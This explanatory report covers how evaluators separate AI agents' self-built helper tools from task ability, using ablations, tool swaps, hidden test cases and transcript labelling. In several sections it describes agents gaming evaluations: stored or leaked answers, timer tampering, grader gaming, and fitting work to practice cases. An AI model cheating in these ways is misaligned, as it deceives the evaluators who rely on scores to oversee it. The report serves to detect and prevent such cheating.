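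Agents also built tools in the UK AI Security Institute's study. Researchers read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks and noticed that three of the nine models built Python scripts step by step, writing their reasoning into the code as comments. The researchers didn't count the scripts or compare attempts with and without them.

### Telling a helper tool from cheating

A program that makes an agent faster may be a way of cheating rather than a helper tool. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, so that the agent solves the task "in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". They divide cheating into *solution contamination*, where the agent gets information that improperly reveals the answer, and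 *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

Four scripts for the invoice task show where the lines fall:

| What the script does | What it is |
|---|---|
| Finds the date and total in each file | A helper tool |
| Prints dates and totals saved from an earlier attempt at the same files | A stored answer |
| Copies them from an answer sheet left in the folder by mistake | A leaked solution |
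| Changes the clock so that the evaluation stops the agent later | Interference with the timer |

Running the script on new files of the same kind helps to distinguish a helper tool, which should still work, from stored answers, which will be useless. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* similarly suggests adding hidden cases with different values to coding tasks. Failing on new files isn't proof of cheating, though, because a legitimate script may depend too heavily on the layout of the files it was written for.

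Where a script gets its information matters, as well as what it does with it. CAISI gives the example of an agent that repairs old software by looking up how someone else later fixed the same fault. A programmer facing a new fault couldn't do that, so the evaluation no longer measures the skill it was meant to measure. None of CAISI's examples involves a timer, but its definition would cover an agent that alters the clock in a timed evaluation, because doing so changes the conditions of the measurement.

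Other cases depend on the rules. In code-breaking tasks, CAISI counts it as legitimate for an agent to consult FactorDB, a public database of the factors of large numbers, even though the agent is fetching stored answers to part of its problem. For one set of security tasks, CAISI found that its rules had been too broad. They told agents not to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, although human researchers would often download the program's source code to inspect and test it. The new rules allow this but still forbid looking up published attacks. An evaluator who wants to allow helper tools should likewise say in advance what the agent may build, download and carry over.

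Successful cheating was uncommon in CAISI's logs. Hamin and Edelman report it in at least 0.3% of logs on one security benchmark, 0.3% on a coding benchmark and 4.8% on an internal security benchmark. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be different now. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For instance, some agents removed the protections from a local copy of a program that they were supposed to attack on another machine. CAISI presumes they were trying to change the real target. But the evaluators had supplied the copy for testing, so the edit could also have been an honest experiment. A reader who can't tell which it was should label the step as uncertain, because counting it as preparation might credit the agent with a tool it never meant to build.

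### Labelling thousands of transcripts

Thousands of transcripts are too many to read this closely, and many of those in the UK AI Security Institute's study run to more than 10,000 words. The researchers therefore read a sample, used simple programs to count things such as message types, and asked a language model about individual messages.

A simple program can also find many of the helper tools an agent makes. It can list each file the agent created, find the later commands that ran it and add up the time between them. It will miss tools that the agent typed directly into the command line, and it can't distinguish a script that extracts invoice totals from one that merely renames files. A person or a language model has to handle those cases.

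The UK AI Security Institute's researchers got more reliable answers when they gave the labelling model one message at a time instead of a whole transcript. Asking one question about every message in 90 failed attempts cost about £30. At that rate, asking it about all 6,390 attempts would cost roughly £2,100, or less if the successful ones are shorter. But preparation is harder to recognise from a single message than a refusal, because a script's purpose may only become clear when the agent uses it much later.

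CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three reviewer models each read the whole transcript, along with the original score, the intended solution and a rubric with examples of what to flag and what not to flag. They rate their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10, giving reasons and message numbers. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every case of successful cheating. CAISI recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, because people can discard false alarms but won't see what the reviewers missed.

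Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, used a labelling model to follow one very long run from start to finish. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, had to do a machine-learning project and write a paper about it. It could hand work to other agents, and a person was available to solve practical problems. The labelling model labelled each of the 580 outputs in the agent's main transcript with a research activity, such as debugging, designing an experiment or writing up.

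The run began with a long period of practical work and little research. The human operator often helped the agent sort out its permissions and find out what tools and resources it had. Such work used about 2.2 million of the 14.5 million tokens that Pilditch and colleagues assigned to activities. Most of it fits the definition of preparation, but a different setup could have made much of it unnecessary, so it doesn't show that the agent chose to invest in tools.

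The timeline is also measured in turns, so it shows the order of events but not how long they took. A timeline measured in turns can look quite different from one measured in time, as the invoice example shows.

### Checking the model that does the labelling

Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label every output five times, and all five labels agreed for 81.7% of the outputs. This shows the labels are fairly stable, but a model can make the same mistake five times. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge this and call for comparison with independent human labels. Claude Opus 4.7 was also the model under evaluation. If it doesn't recognise a certain kind of work as preparation while doing it, it may not recognise it when labelling either.

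The labelling model also gave each output only one main label. It marked just two of the 580 outputs as forming hypotheses, which may mean that the agent rarely formed them, or that it usually did so while doing something else. This kind of labelling could also miss preparation when an agent improves a script and records a result in the same turn.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to test the labels a model assigns to transcripts. The guide brings together practices from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, the evaluation group METR and others. The evaluator picks transcripts that cover successes, failures, uncertain cases and every label. People then label them, ideally without seeing the model's labels or knowing what result the researcher expects. The sample must include transcripts in which the model found nothing, because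 otherwise the evaluator can't measure what it misses. For a judgement such as whether an agent is preparing, several people should label the same transcripts so that the evaluator can see how often they agree.

In the guide's own example, Dubois and colleagues used 400 samples to test a model that detects refusals, and report that it chose the right one of four labels 99.0% of the time. They name GPT-5 as the model they tested but then give the result for Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which model the figure is for. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the method, because a new labelling model needs a new test. Refusals are also relatively easy to judge, and a model that labels them well may do much worse at labelling preparation.

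Harder judgements have given less consistent results. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used models to look for problems such as broken tools and leaked answers. The models found real flaws in five widely used benchmarks, including some that a person reading a random sample would probably have missed. They also missed some flaws, and their performance varied greatly between benchmarks, types of flaw and labelling models. The people who checked the final results could see the models' answers, so they may have agreed with the models more often than they would have in a blind test.

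Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts a reviewer must read without finding a problem to be confident that it affects fewer than 5% of them. If a share $r$ of transcripts has the problem and the reviewer catches a share $s$ of those, the chance of finding none in $n$ transcripts is

$$(1-rs)^n.$$

For a person who catches 80% of cases, the chance of finding none drops below 5% after 74 transcripts. For a model that catches half of them, it takes 119. These are close to the minimums that Mohl and colleagues give, about 75 and 120. An evaluator who wants to claim that agents rarely build helper tools on a particular test needs just as many transcripts, so finding none in 20 would not be enough.

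### Do the tools help, or do better agents build them?

Even perfect labels can't show that a tool raised the score. Suppose two agents make 50 runs each. The stronger agent succeeds in 70% of its runs and the weaker one in 20%, whether or not they build a tool. But the stronger agent builds one in 40 of its runs and the weaker one in only 10:

| | Runs with a tool | Successes | Runs without a tool | Successes |
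|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent | 40 | 28 | 10 | 7 |
| Weaker agent | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| Both | 50 | 30 | 50 | 15 |

Runs with a tool succeed 60% of the time and runs without one 30%, although the tools make no difference. *CEO-Bench* has the same problem. Its best agents write sophisticated programs, but they also forecast better and spend their money differently, so their success doesn't show how much the programs helped.

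Looking at each agent separately removes the false effect in this table, but not every other difference between the runs. An agent may build a tool because its first approach has failed, as the chess players did, which makes tools more common in runs that were already going badly. Failed runs also tend to last longer, which leaves more time to build something. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, most transcripts with fewer than 100 messages were successes, and an agent that finds the answer that quickly has little reason to write a script. Comparing transcripts could therefore make useful tools look harmful.

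The UK AI Security Institute leaves it to future research to determine whether a particular behaviour caused a particular outcome. To test this for helper tools, researchers would need to control whether the agent can build or keep them, and compare the scores.

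## Separating preparation from task ability by experiment

To find out what a tool adds to a score, an evaluator has to change the preparation, or the task it was meant for, and keep everything else the same. There are six ways to do this:

| Test | What the change in score measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool | How much the tool adds for that agent | The agent may build a replacement, or gain the time it would have spent building |
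| Give one agent's tool to another | Whether the agents differ in the tools they build or in how they do the task | The tool may suit its maker best, and the second agent gets it without spending time on it |
| Vary the preparation budget | How much preparation the agent needs before it helps | A longer wait may change something else as well |
| Wipe carry-over between tasks | How much earlier tasks help with later ones | The wipe may miss some of what the agent kept |
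| Change the task so that the prepared tool no longer fits | How much the score depends on that particular tool | The new version may be harder for everyone |
| Score on hidden cases | How much of the tool's benefit holds on new cases | The hidden cases may be of a different kind, or reject correct work |

A limited search of papers from 2026 found no study that removes or swaps agents' own helper tools under a deadline. The opening section described a test in which an agent's stored functions added 3 points, but that test had no deadline. The results below involve developer-supplied tools, written instructions, or preparation that takes only a couple of seconds.

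### Removing the tool

Even for a simple tool such as the invoice script, "removing" it can mean several things. With the long files and a 60-minute limit, the results would be:

| What the evaluator does | Files in 60 minutes |
|---|---|
| Lets the agent write the script | 40 |
| Forbids scripts | 10 |
| Deletes the script as soon as it is finished | 6 |
| Gives the agent a finished script at the start | 60 |

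The agent finishes 30 more files when it builds a script than when scripts are forbidden. With a ready-made script, it finishes 50 more than under the ban, so the time spent building the script accounts for the 20-file difference. Deleting the script gives the lowest score because the agent loses both the script and the 20 minutes it took to write. However, the agent keeps whatever it learned about the files while writing the script. If it finished eight files after the deletion instead of six, the extra two would suggest that it had learned to work faster by hand.

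A ban is hard to enforce on an agent with a command line. *CUAWright* (2026), which gives computer-using agents a workspace for their own code, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one program in 89 of its evaluation tasks (84.8%). It made 776 programs and ran 192 of them more than once. Deleting each program after its first use would therefore not affect the other three quarters, some of which may still have been useful. In one task, the agent combined all the images on a desktop into a single picture to find the medical records without opening each image.

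The biggest drop comes from *SimuVerity* (2026), which tests whether agents can build working models in Simulink, a program for simulating engineering systems. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 78.46 points with the full set of tools and 7.88 when it could no longer run simulations. But the experiment used only ten tasks, chosen because the agent did well on them with the full set of tools. Including tasks that the agent fails even with simulations would have made the average drop smaller.

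*SimuVerity* also includes a condition that removes the whole tool interface and leaves the agent with batch runs. The agent scored 18.23 in this condition, higher than when it lost only the simulations. The effects of the tools evidently don't add up, so an evaluator can't remove tools one at a time and treat each drop as that tool's share of the score. Each drop applies only to an agent that still has all the other tools.

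Agents may also replace what the evaluator removes. *TSFLab* (2026) gives agents a workbench for forecasting research and removes one part of it at a time, on four tasks with three attempts each. Removing the guide, which contains instructions and reusable skills, lowered the completion rate the most. Agents then wrote their own code to load the data, and every rejected attempt split one of the datasets at the wrong points. The drop therefore measures how much better the guide was than the agents' own substitute, and it understates the guide's full value if a poor substitute is better than none.

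Other tools can't be removed separately. *OpenSage* (2026) describes an agent that creates new tools on top of a toolkit for security work. Its developers wanted to know what each contributed, but the toolkit would have been unusable in practice without tool creation, so they replaced both with a plain terminal. A drop in the score could therefore come from losing either one. The test also may not have stopped tool creation, since an agent with a terminal can still write scripts.

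### Giving one agent's tool to another

Removing a tool shows how much it helps one agent. To find out why one agent beats another, the evaluator can have them exchange tools. Suppose agents A and B get these scores:

| | No tool | B's tool | A's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 | not tested | 80 |
| Agent B | 45 | 55 | 75 |

With their own tools, A leads by 80 to 55. Giving A's tool to B raises B's score by 20 points, so 20 of the 25 points come from A having built a better tool. The other 5 are the difference that remains when both agents use the same tool, and come from the task work. Writing $S(A,a)$ for A's score with A's tool and $S(B,b)$ for B's score with B's, the calculation is

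$$S(A,a)-S(B,b)=\underbrace{S(B,a)-S(B,b)}_{\text{tool-building: }20}+\underbrace{S(A,a)-S(B,a)}_{\text{task work: }5}.$$

The scores without tools support this split, because A leads by 5 points there too.

The formula works in this example because A's tool adds 30 points for either agent, but real tools may suit some users better than others. Suppose A's tool relies on shortcuts that only A knows, and B scores only 50 with it. The formula then assigns −5 points to tool-building and 30 to task work. The 30 points overstate A's advantage in task ability, since A scores only 5 points higher than B without tools. Most of those points come from how well A and its tool work together, and the formula has no separate term for that.

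Filling in the missing cell, A's score with B's tool, helps to detect the problem. If A scores 60, both calculations give the same split, because switching to B's tool lowers A's score by 20 points and A beats B by 5 when both use B's tool. If A scores 70, the second calculation gives 10 points for tool-building and 15 for task work. The evaluator should then report both splits, because neither tool is the obvious one to use for the comparison.

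Under a deadline, the evaluator also has to account for the time A spent building. If A spends 20 minutes of the hour writing an invoice script, it may finish only 40 files, while B, given the same script at the start, can finish 60. B would look much better than A even if they were equally good. To avoid this, the evaluator can start B with 40 minutes left or give both agents the finished script at the start. B should also work on files that A hasn't seen, in case the script contains stored answers.

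A swap needs more runs than an ordinary comparison because it divides one difference into smaller ones. If every score in the example has an independent standard error of 2 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.8 points, and a 95% interval of roughly ±5.5 points. That is precise enough to establish that A builds the better tool, but not that A is better at the task.

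*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends running both versions on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task, so that differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. Both versions must also start from the same state. Jarmak treated one of her own planned comparisons as invalid because one version altered the code before giving it to the agent. A swap could be invalid for the same reason if B received A's script in a folder that also held some of A's finished work.

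### A slow model that prepares a fast one

The closest real case to a tool swap uses instructions instead of programs. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six types of game. It is separate from the Realtime-Bench discussed earlier. The model reads a text description of the game and picks from a list of legal actions, while the clock is either paused or live. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure progress towards a fixed target in each game.

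Pan and colleagues set aside 60 tasks, ten per game type, for the final tests. On these, they compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which takes about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a model that only chooses between given options and takes about half a second. They then had Sol write instructions for Jev:

| Game | Sol, paused | Sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live | Jev, live, with Sol's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
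| Mario | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 | 25.0 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 | 26.6 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 | 27.8 |
| Temple (running and dodging) | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 | 24.9 |
| River (flying and shooting) | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 | 24.9 |
| Bird (flying through gaps) | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 16.0 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 | 24.2 |

Sol is clearly ahead of Jev when the games are paused, but clearly behind when they keep running. The tasks, instructions and legal actions were the same in both conditions, so Sol's score dropped because of the clock, not because it lacks skill at choosing moves. An evaluator who tested only with a live clock would underestimate how well Sol understands these games.

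Sol's instructions put that understanding to use without making the game wait. The process has four steps:

1. Jev plays a separate set of practice tasks live, and the system records what it saw, what it did and how late each action arrived.
2. Sol studies the failures. It goes back to saved moments in those games and tries other moves with the game paused or slowed down.
3. Sol drafts instructions, and Jev tries them at live speed. Sol revises the draft based on the results.
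4. Jev plays ten further tasks per game type with the finished instructions. The new instructions replace the old ones only if its average score goes up.

The lessons are short rules that Jev can apply quickly. One Mario rule is to release the jump button before starting another jump, and one Snake rule is to keep an escape route open instead of chasing food into a dead end. Jev always played without Sol's involvement. After two rounds, its average on the final test tasks had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, and its scores had improved in every game type.

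Both kinds of practice seem to have mattered. When Sol wrote instructions only from Jev's failures, Jev's average after one round was 13.08, slightly below its starting score of 13.51. The average was 14.14 when Sol could also try out moves itself, 13.07 when only Jev could practise with the draft, and 19.35 when both could practise. But Pan and colleagues didn't give each version the same amount of practice, so some of the full method's advantage may come from the extra practice.

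Jev's live score with instructions is close to its paused score without them. The instructions may simply have made Jev a better player, so the similar scores don't show that they undid most of the harm caused by the clock. Testing Jev on paused games with the instructions would help distinguish these explanations. If its paused score also rose by about 11 points, the benefit would have little to do with timing.

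Pan and colleagues also gave the finished instructions, unchanged, to three other models:

| Model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| StartLux 4B | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| StartLux 27B | 16.6 | 20.4 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | 6.0 | 7.3 |

All three improved, so the instructions contain something that isn't specific to Jev. But the gains were very unequal, and the smaller StartLux model overtook the larger one. Most of the smaller model's gain came from Temple, where its score rose from 2.0 to 64.5. Without Temple, its average rose by only about 3 points. The larger model got worse at Temple and Tetris. The same preparation can therefore suit some models better than others. If an evaluator had tested the instructions on only one of the StartLux models, the estimate of their usefulness would have depended heavily on which model was chosen.

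The score does not include the work that went into the instructions. Two rounds for all six game types cost $24.39 in model fees and required saved games that Sol could replay at will. Each set of instructions was for a game that Jev would play again, so the gains are weak evidence about performance in a game that neither model has practised.

### Varying the preparation time

The cleanest test of preparation time, in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026), involves a tool that takes about two seconds to build. The paper studies agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In the main task, an agent must press one of three keys in response to a prompt that appears briefly. An ordinary agent looks at the prompt, generates a response and often presses the right key too late.

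In their alternative, the model uses the quiet time before the prompt to write a small decision tree listing what might appear and what to do in each case, such as "if the prompt asks for Enter, press Enter". When the screen changes, the same model picks the matching branch with a very short response, and the system carries out the action stored there.

In the main experiment, the tree was always ready before the countdown to the prompt began. Given the same hidden sequence of prompts and 650 milliseconds to respond, the agent with a tree succeeded in 33 of 42 trials and the ordinary agent in 21. Two other agents planned ahead without a tree, one by preparing a fixed sequence of actions and the other by predicting the next two steps. Neither succeeded in any trial, so planning ahead wasn't enough by itself. With the tree, the agent generated 3.2 times as many tokens per trial.

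To vary the preparation time, Dong and colleagues started the countdown before the model began writing its tree. They had predicted how much time it would need by adding a safety margin of half a second to the time within which the model finishes 95% of its trees:

$$1.9 + 0.5 = 2.4 \text{ seconds}.$$

They then ran 42 paired trials at each of four settings, with a response window of 700 milliseconds:

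| Preparation time | Successes with a tree | Successes of the ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0 | 37 |
| 1 second | 0 | 26 |
| 2 seconds | 36 | 37 |
| 4 seconds | 42 | 0 |

With one second or less, the prompt appeared while the model was still writing, and the agent missed it every time. It never pressed a wrong key at any of the four settings. At two seconds, just below the predicted threshold, it usually had a tree but did no better than the ordinary agent.

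Dong and colleagues warn against taking the tree's 42-point lead at four seconds at face value, because it comes partly from an unrelated fault in the ordinary agent. A longer preparation time also made that agent wait longer, and after about eight checks of an unchanging screen, it began writing its actions in a format that the software rejected. It failed because of these formatting errors, not because it was slow. The 42 successes with a tree are still evidence that four seconds is long enough to prepare one.

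The ordinary agent's drop to 26 at a one-second delay is another side effect. The agent checks the screen at regular intervals, and changing the delay changes where in that cycle the prompt appears. So the comparison group's results varied even though it did no preparation.

This leaves the 2.4-second prediction less well supported than it first appears. Most of the improvement came between one and two seconds, as expected, since the model usually finished a tree in about 1.8 seconds. The point at which the tree starts to beat the ordinary agent is less clear, because there was no setting between two and four seconds and the comparison at four is unreliable. Repeating the four-second comparison with the format problem fixed, and adding a setting at three seconds, would resolve most of this uncertainty. An evaluator who varies a longer preparation budget should likewise include a group that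 waits without preparing, and check that its score stays the same.

### When the tool is good but the agent can't use it

Dong and colleagues also separated building a tree from using it. One of their models, UI-Venus, wrote valid trees but often picked the wrong branch, and it succeeded in 11 of 42 trials, compared with 13 for the ordinary agent. In a second experiment, the correct branch was chosen automatically whenever the tree contained it. UI-Venus then succeeded in 22 trials, compared with 12 for the ordinary agent. This resembles a tool swap in which the second agent uses the tool perfectly, and it suggests that UI-Venus was limited by its ability to choose the right branch.

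But the trees also changed between the experiments. They included the correct outcome 22% of the time in the first and 59% in the second, even though the settings were the same. Dong and colleagues had predicted that perfect choices wouldn't be enough to beat the ordinary agent, but the prediction failed because the trees were better than expected. They conclude that the choice of branch decides the result only when the tree covers enough of the possible prompts. An evaluator can prevent such changes between experiments by saving the tools from the first and reusing them in the second.

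In another experiment there were five possible prompts, some more likely than others. The agent with a tree failed all 42 trials, while the ordinary agent succeeded in 39. Yet the trees were good, and in 40 trials the agent picked the right branch in time. The model had set each branch's confidence score to the probability of that prompt appearing, which was never above 35%. The software acted only on scores of at least 45%, so it blocked every correct choice. Changing that one rule would have made the preparation valuable. When a tool fails in a swap, it is worth checking whether the new user could run it before blaming the tool.

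### Wiping carry-over and changing the task

The next test measures how much an agent benefits from preparation it did in earlier tasks. Suppose an agent has four one-hour sessions with long invoice files. If it can keep its script, it finishes 40 files in the first session and 60 in each of the others, or 220 in total. If the evaluator wipes everything between sessions, the agent has to write the script each time and finishes 160. If it worked by hand in all four sessions, it would finish 40 in total. Keeping the script therefore adds 60 files, and writing it adds 120 even if the agent has to start again every hour.

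The comparison works only if the wipe removes everything the agent has saved, including any copy of its script in the workspace, notes, conversation or a memory that the harness manages. If the evaluator deletes only the workspace, an agent with the code in its notes will be almost as fast as before, and the evaluator will wrongly conclude that carry-over hardly matters. The two groups should score about the same in their first sessions, when there is nothing to wipe yet. If they don't, the agents may have been told different things, which could affect scores because an agent that expects to lose its files has less reason to write a script that will also work next month.

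The evaluator can also leave the script in place and change the layout of the files so that the script no longer finds the totals. Working by hand should still take 6 minutes per file. An agent that falls from 60 files to 40 has had to write a new script, and one that finishes 55 has repaired the old one in five minutes. Both still finish more than the 10 files an agent completes by hand, so the fall shows dependence on that one script, not on preparation in general. The old script may also keep running and record wrong totals, which the evaluator will notice only by counting correct files.

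The change must not make the task harder in other ways. A good check is to run an agent that has no tool on both versions of the task, because its score should stay the same. In some variants of the door-and-key game, the random names would have failed this check because they made a model lose track of what it was holding.

Dong and colleagues provide some evidence from tasks that do or don't suit their trees. On 39 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, a separate set with changing screens and deadlines, the ordinary agent succeeded on 7 and the agent with a tree on 6. The totals hide a clear pattern:

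- All four tasks that only the agent with a tree completed were dashboards with a deadline, where the model could list the possible responses in advance.
- All five that only the ordinary agent completed needed several steps, or a value or screen position that appeared too late to include in the tree.

The pattern is what we would expect if a prepared tool helps only when it fits the task. But these are different tasks, so they could also differ in difficulty, and only nine tasks separate the two agents.

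### Scoring on hidden cases

Hidden cases test whether a tool, or a solution made with its help, works beyond the examples the agent had. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole and colleagues found an average gap of 18 points between scores on the provided and hidden cases (95% interval 16.0 to 19.3). This average covers the 21 tasks where they could apply the same scoring formula to both.

That average covers several kinds of hidden case:

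| How the provided cases relate to the hidden ones | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way | 10.6 points |
| Supplied with their answers | 20.9 points |
| Different by design | 23.8 points |

Two tasks in the last group account for much of its gap. One requires a method that detects faults in machines the agent has no data from, and the other requires a method that fills in missing parts of satellite images of new regions. Their provided scores are 67 and 70 points too high. Leaving out both tasks reduces the gap to 9.0 points for that group and to 12 points overall. A large gap on such tasks mostly shows that applying a method to new machines or regions is hard, whatever tools the agent used.

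When the provided and hidden cases are drawn in the same way, a gap between their scores is stronger evidence that the agent fitted its work to the examples. The gap was at most 3.1 points on five of the nine such tasks, but it was 54 points on a task about compressing database changes. In one failure, GPT-6.1 Sol was supposed to speed up an interpreter, the software that runs programs in a given language, but it sped up the practice programs instead. In another, Gemini 4 Argon reproduced two example machine parts perfectly from their drawings, but scored 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on similar hidden parts. One in seven of all the software attempts passed every provided check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

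The gap can also affect rankings. Argon had a gap of 35 points, compared with 10 to 22 for the other thirteen models. It ranked eighth on the hidden cases but would have ranked fifth on the provided ones.

None of this shows how much of the gap comes from helper tools. For that, the evaluator needs runs without the tool as well. Suppose these are the scores:

| | Provided cases | Hidden cases |
|---|---|---|
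| With the tool | 90 | 70 |
| Without the tool | 60 | 55 |

The tool adds 30 points on the provided cases and 15 on the hidden ones, so half of its benefit carries over. With the tool, the agent scores 20 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, but 5 of those points would be there without it. Someone who looked only at the top row would attribute all 20 to the tool and miss that it still helps on new cases.

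Cole and colleagues ran one experiment that came close to such a test. They took GPT-6.1 Sol's finished programs for turning drawings and scans into 3D models and removed the parts that checked each model against its input. Scores fell more on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, which suggests that the checks were better at catching errors on familiar examples. But the checks were part of the work Sol submitted, and Sol didn't redo the task without them, so the result doesn't show whether writing them was a good use of its time.

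Agents need some feedback while they build, but giving it to them can reveal the hidden test cases. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that make code run faster, avoids this with two secret random seeds. One generates inputs for a scoring tool that the agent can use as it works, and the other generates inputs for the final grade. The agent can therefore measure its progress but can't tune its program to the final inputs. The timing test also switches between several inputs, so a program that returns its previous answer instead of computing a new one will fail.

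Hidden cases can also be wrong. In SWE-bench, a set of real software faults for agents to fix, some tests check for details that the task description never mentions, so they reject valid fixes. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) uses a language model to find such tests. The model sees the description and the tests, but not the official solution, and rates from 1 to 4 how far the tests go beyond the description. The researchers checked these ratings on tasks with known problems, including 112 where all three human annotators had agreed that the tests might reject a valid fix.

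If a task's grading rejects solutions that fit its description, an agent that builds its own tests from that description would pass them all and still fail the task. Its tool would seem to work only on familiar cases, even though the grading is at fault. When a tool's benefit disappears on hidden cases, the evaluator should read some of the rejected solutions before concluding that the agent built the tool badly.

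## Choosing which score to report

In the running example, the agent has an hour to work through a folder of long invoice files. It finishes 40 files if it writes a script and 10 if the evaluator forbids scripts. People disagree about which number the evaluator should publish. Some argue that building tools is part of an agent's ability, and that people who use agents for real work let them write scripts. Others argue that the higher score reflects the regularity of the benchmark, where one script fits every file, and hides work that nobody counted.

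Much of the disagreement goes away once each side says what it means by "inflated". The word can refer to any of the three complaints in the opening section: that a score leaves out some of the work, that the agents had unequal chances to prepare, or that the score won't predict performance on other work.

### Does preparation inflate a score?

If the clock excludes the 20 minutes of script writing, the critics are right that the score hides work. This is true even if real users allow scripts, because they still have to wait for them. If the clock includes the 20 minutes, the score no longer hides time, though it may still hide money or the developer's labour. METR (2026), in a note on metrics of model ability, recommends counting all costs, such as that of running an experiment, as well as the cost of the model or the person.

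One of the metrics in that note makes it hard to leave out the time an agent spends building a tool. The evaluator fixes a target score and reports how much time the agent needed to reach it. An agent that works by hand needs 60 minutes to finish ten files, and one that writes the script needs 30. For two files, they need 12 and 22 minutes. The second agent's time includes the 20 minutes spent writing the script whatever the target is, but the choice of target can now decide which agent looks better, as the choice of time limit did.

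If agents have unequal chances to prepare, the evaluator has reason to fix the comparison, whether or not any agent builds tools. The evaluator can give every agent the same harness and time limit, or publish a separate score for each harness. If two agents have equal chances and only one thinks of writing a script, its lead reflects a real difference between them.

The complaint about regularity is harder to settle, because real work is often regular too. Suppose a job consists of 100 long files, of which 20 share a layout and the other 80 each have their own. Copying everything by hand takes 600 minutes. An agent that writes one script for the 20 similar files and copies the rest needs

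$$(20 + 20) + 80 \times 6 = 520 \text{ minutes},$$

so preparation saves it 13% of the time, although the one-hour test suggested that it works four times as fast with a script. An agent that writes a script for every layout needs 1,720 minutes, nearly three times as long as copying by hand. On a folder with a single layout, both agents would get the same high score.

Whether the critics are right about a particular benchmark therefore depends on how often items repeat in the job the score is meant to predict. An evaluator can count the repeats or test the agent on a sample of the job. The defenders reasonably argue that building tools is part of the ability, but their argument supports a score that includes the building time and comes from realistic work.

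### A rule for each purpose

| Purpose | How to treat preparation | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating dangerous capability | Allow as much as a determined attacker could do, including reuse of old tools, and state how much it was | The highest score, and whether it was still rising |
| Predicting usefulness at work | Count the build in full for a one-off job, or share it among sessions if the work repeats | Time and cost per finished item, on cases from the job |
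| Comparing models | Count the build in full, wipe carry-over and use the same harness | Scores at several matched limits |
| Comparing with people | Give both sides the same head start, or none | Scores at the same limits, with the tools each side had |
| Judging work on a live clock | Allow a stated budget before the clock starts, then count everything | The value of what the agent did in time |

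For dangerous capabilities, overestimating is usually safer than underestimating, because an attacker can spend weeks building tools and reuse them in every attack. But an overestimate would mislead an office manager who has one unfamiliar folder to process by noon.

These purposes can call for different scores from the same agent, as in the dispute between ARC Prize and OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol.

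### What a single score leaves out

The most extensive evidence for publishing curves comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. They ran each model ten times on every task. The model could submit many answers in each run, and in half of the runs it received a score for each submission. When the conversation grew too long, the harness replaced old messages with summaries so the run could continue.

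| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
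| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks look small partly because McFadyen and colleagues measured them from the top of the usual token range. Published tests of Terminal-Bench use between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of the work, instead measures from 1 million tokens and reports an improvement of about 25% on software tasks by 10 million. The mathematics result is less certain, because the test used only 12 FrontierMath problems and the gain varied widely between models.

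The six models span three generations from each company. The newer ones did better mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them in more of their runs. They used fewer tokens per solution on only some benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early, while the later ones generally kept improving. A small budget can therefore hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's.

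The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI defines a model's time horizon on cybersecurity tasks as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, AISI estimates a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend fitted to models from the past year is about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts them off first.

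If a model's score on a dangerous capability evaluation is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound. All ten models that AISI tested on one set of cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a larger budget still lets the model solve new tasks. Scores at small token budgets are also useful because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, they indicate what someone with few resources could do.

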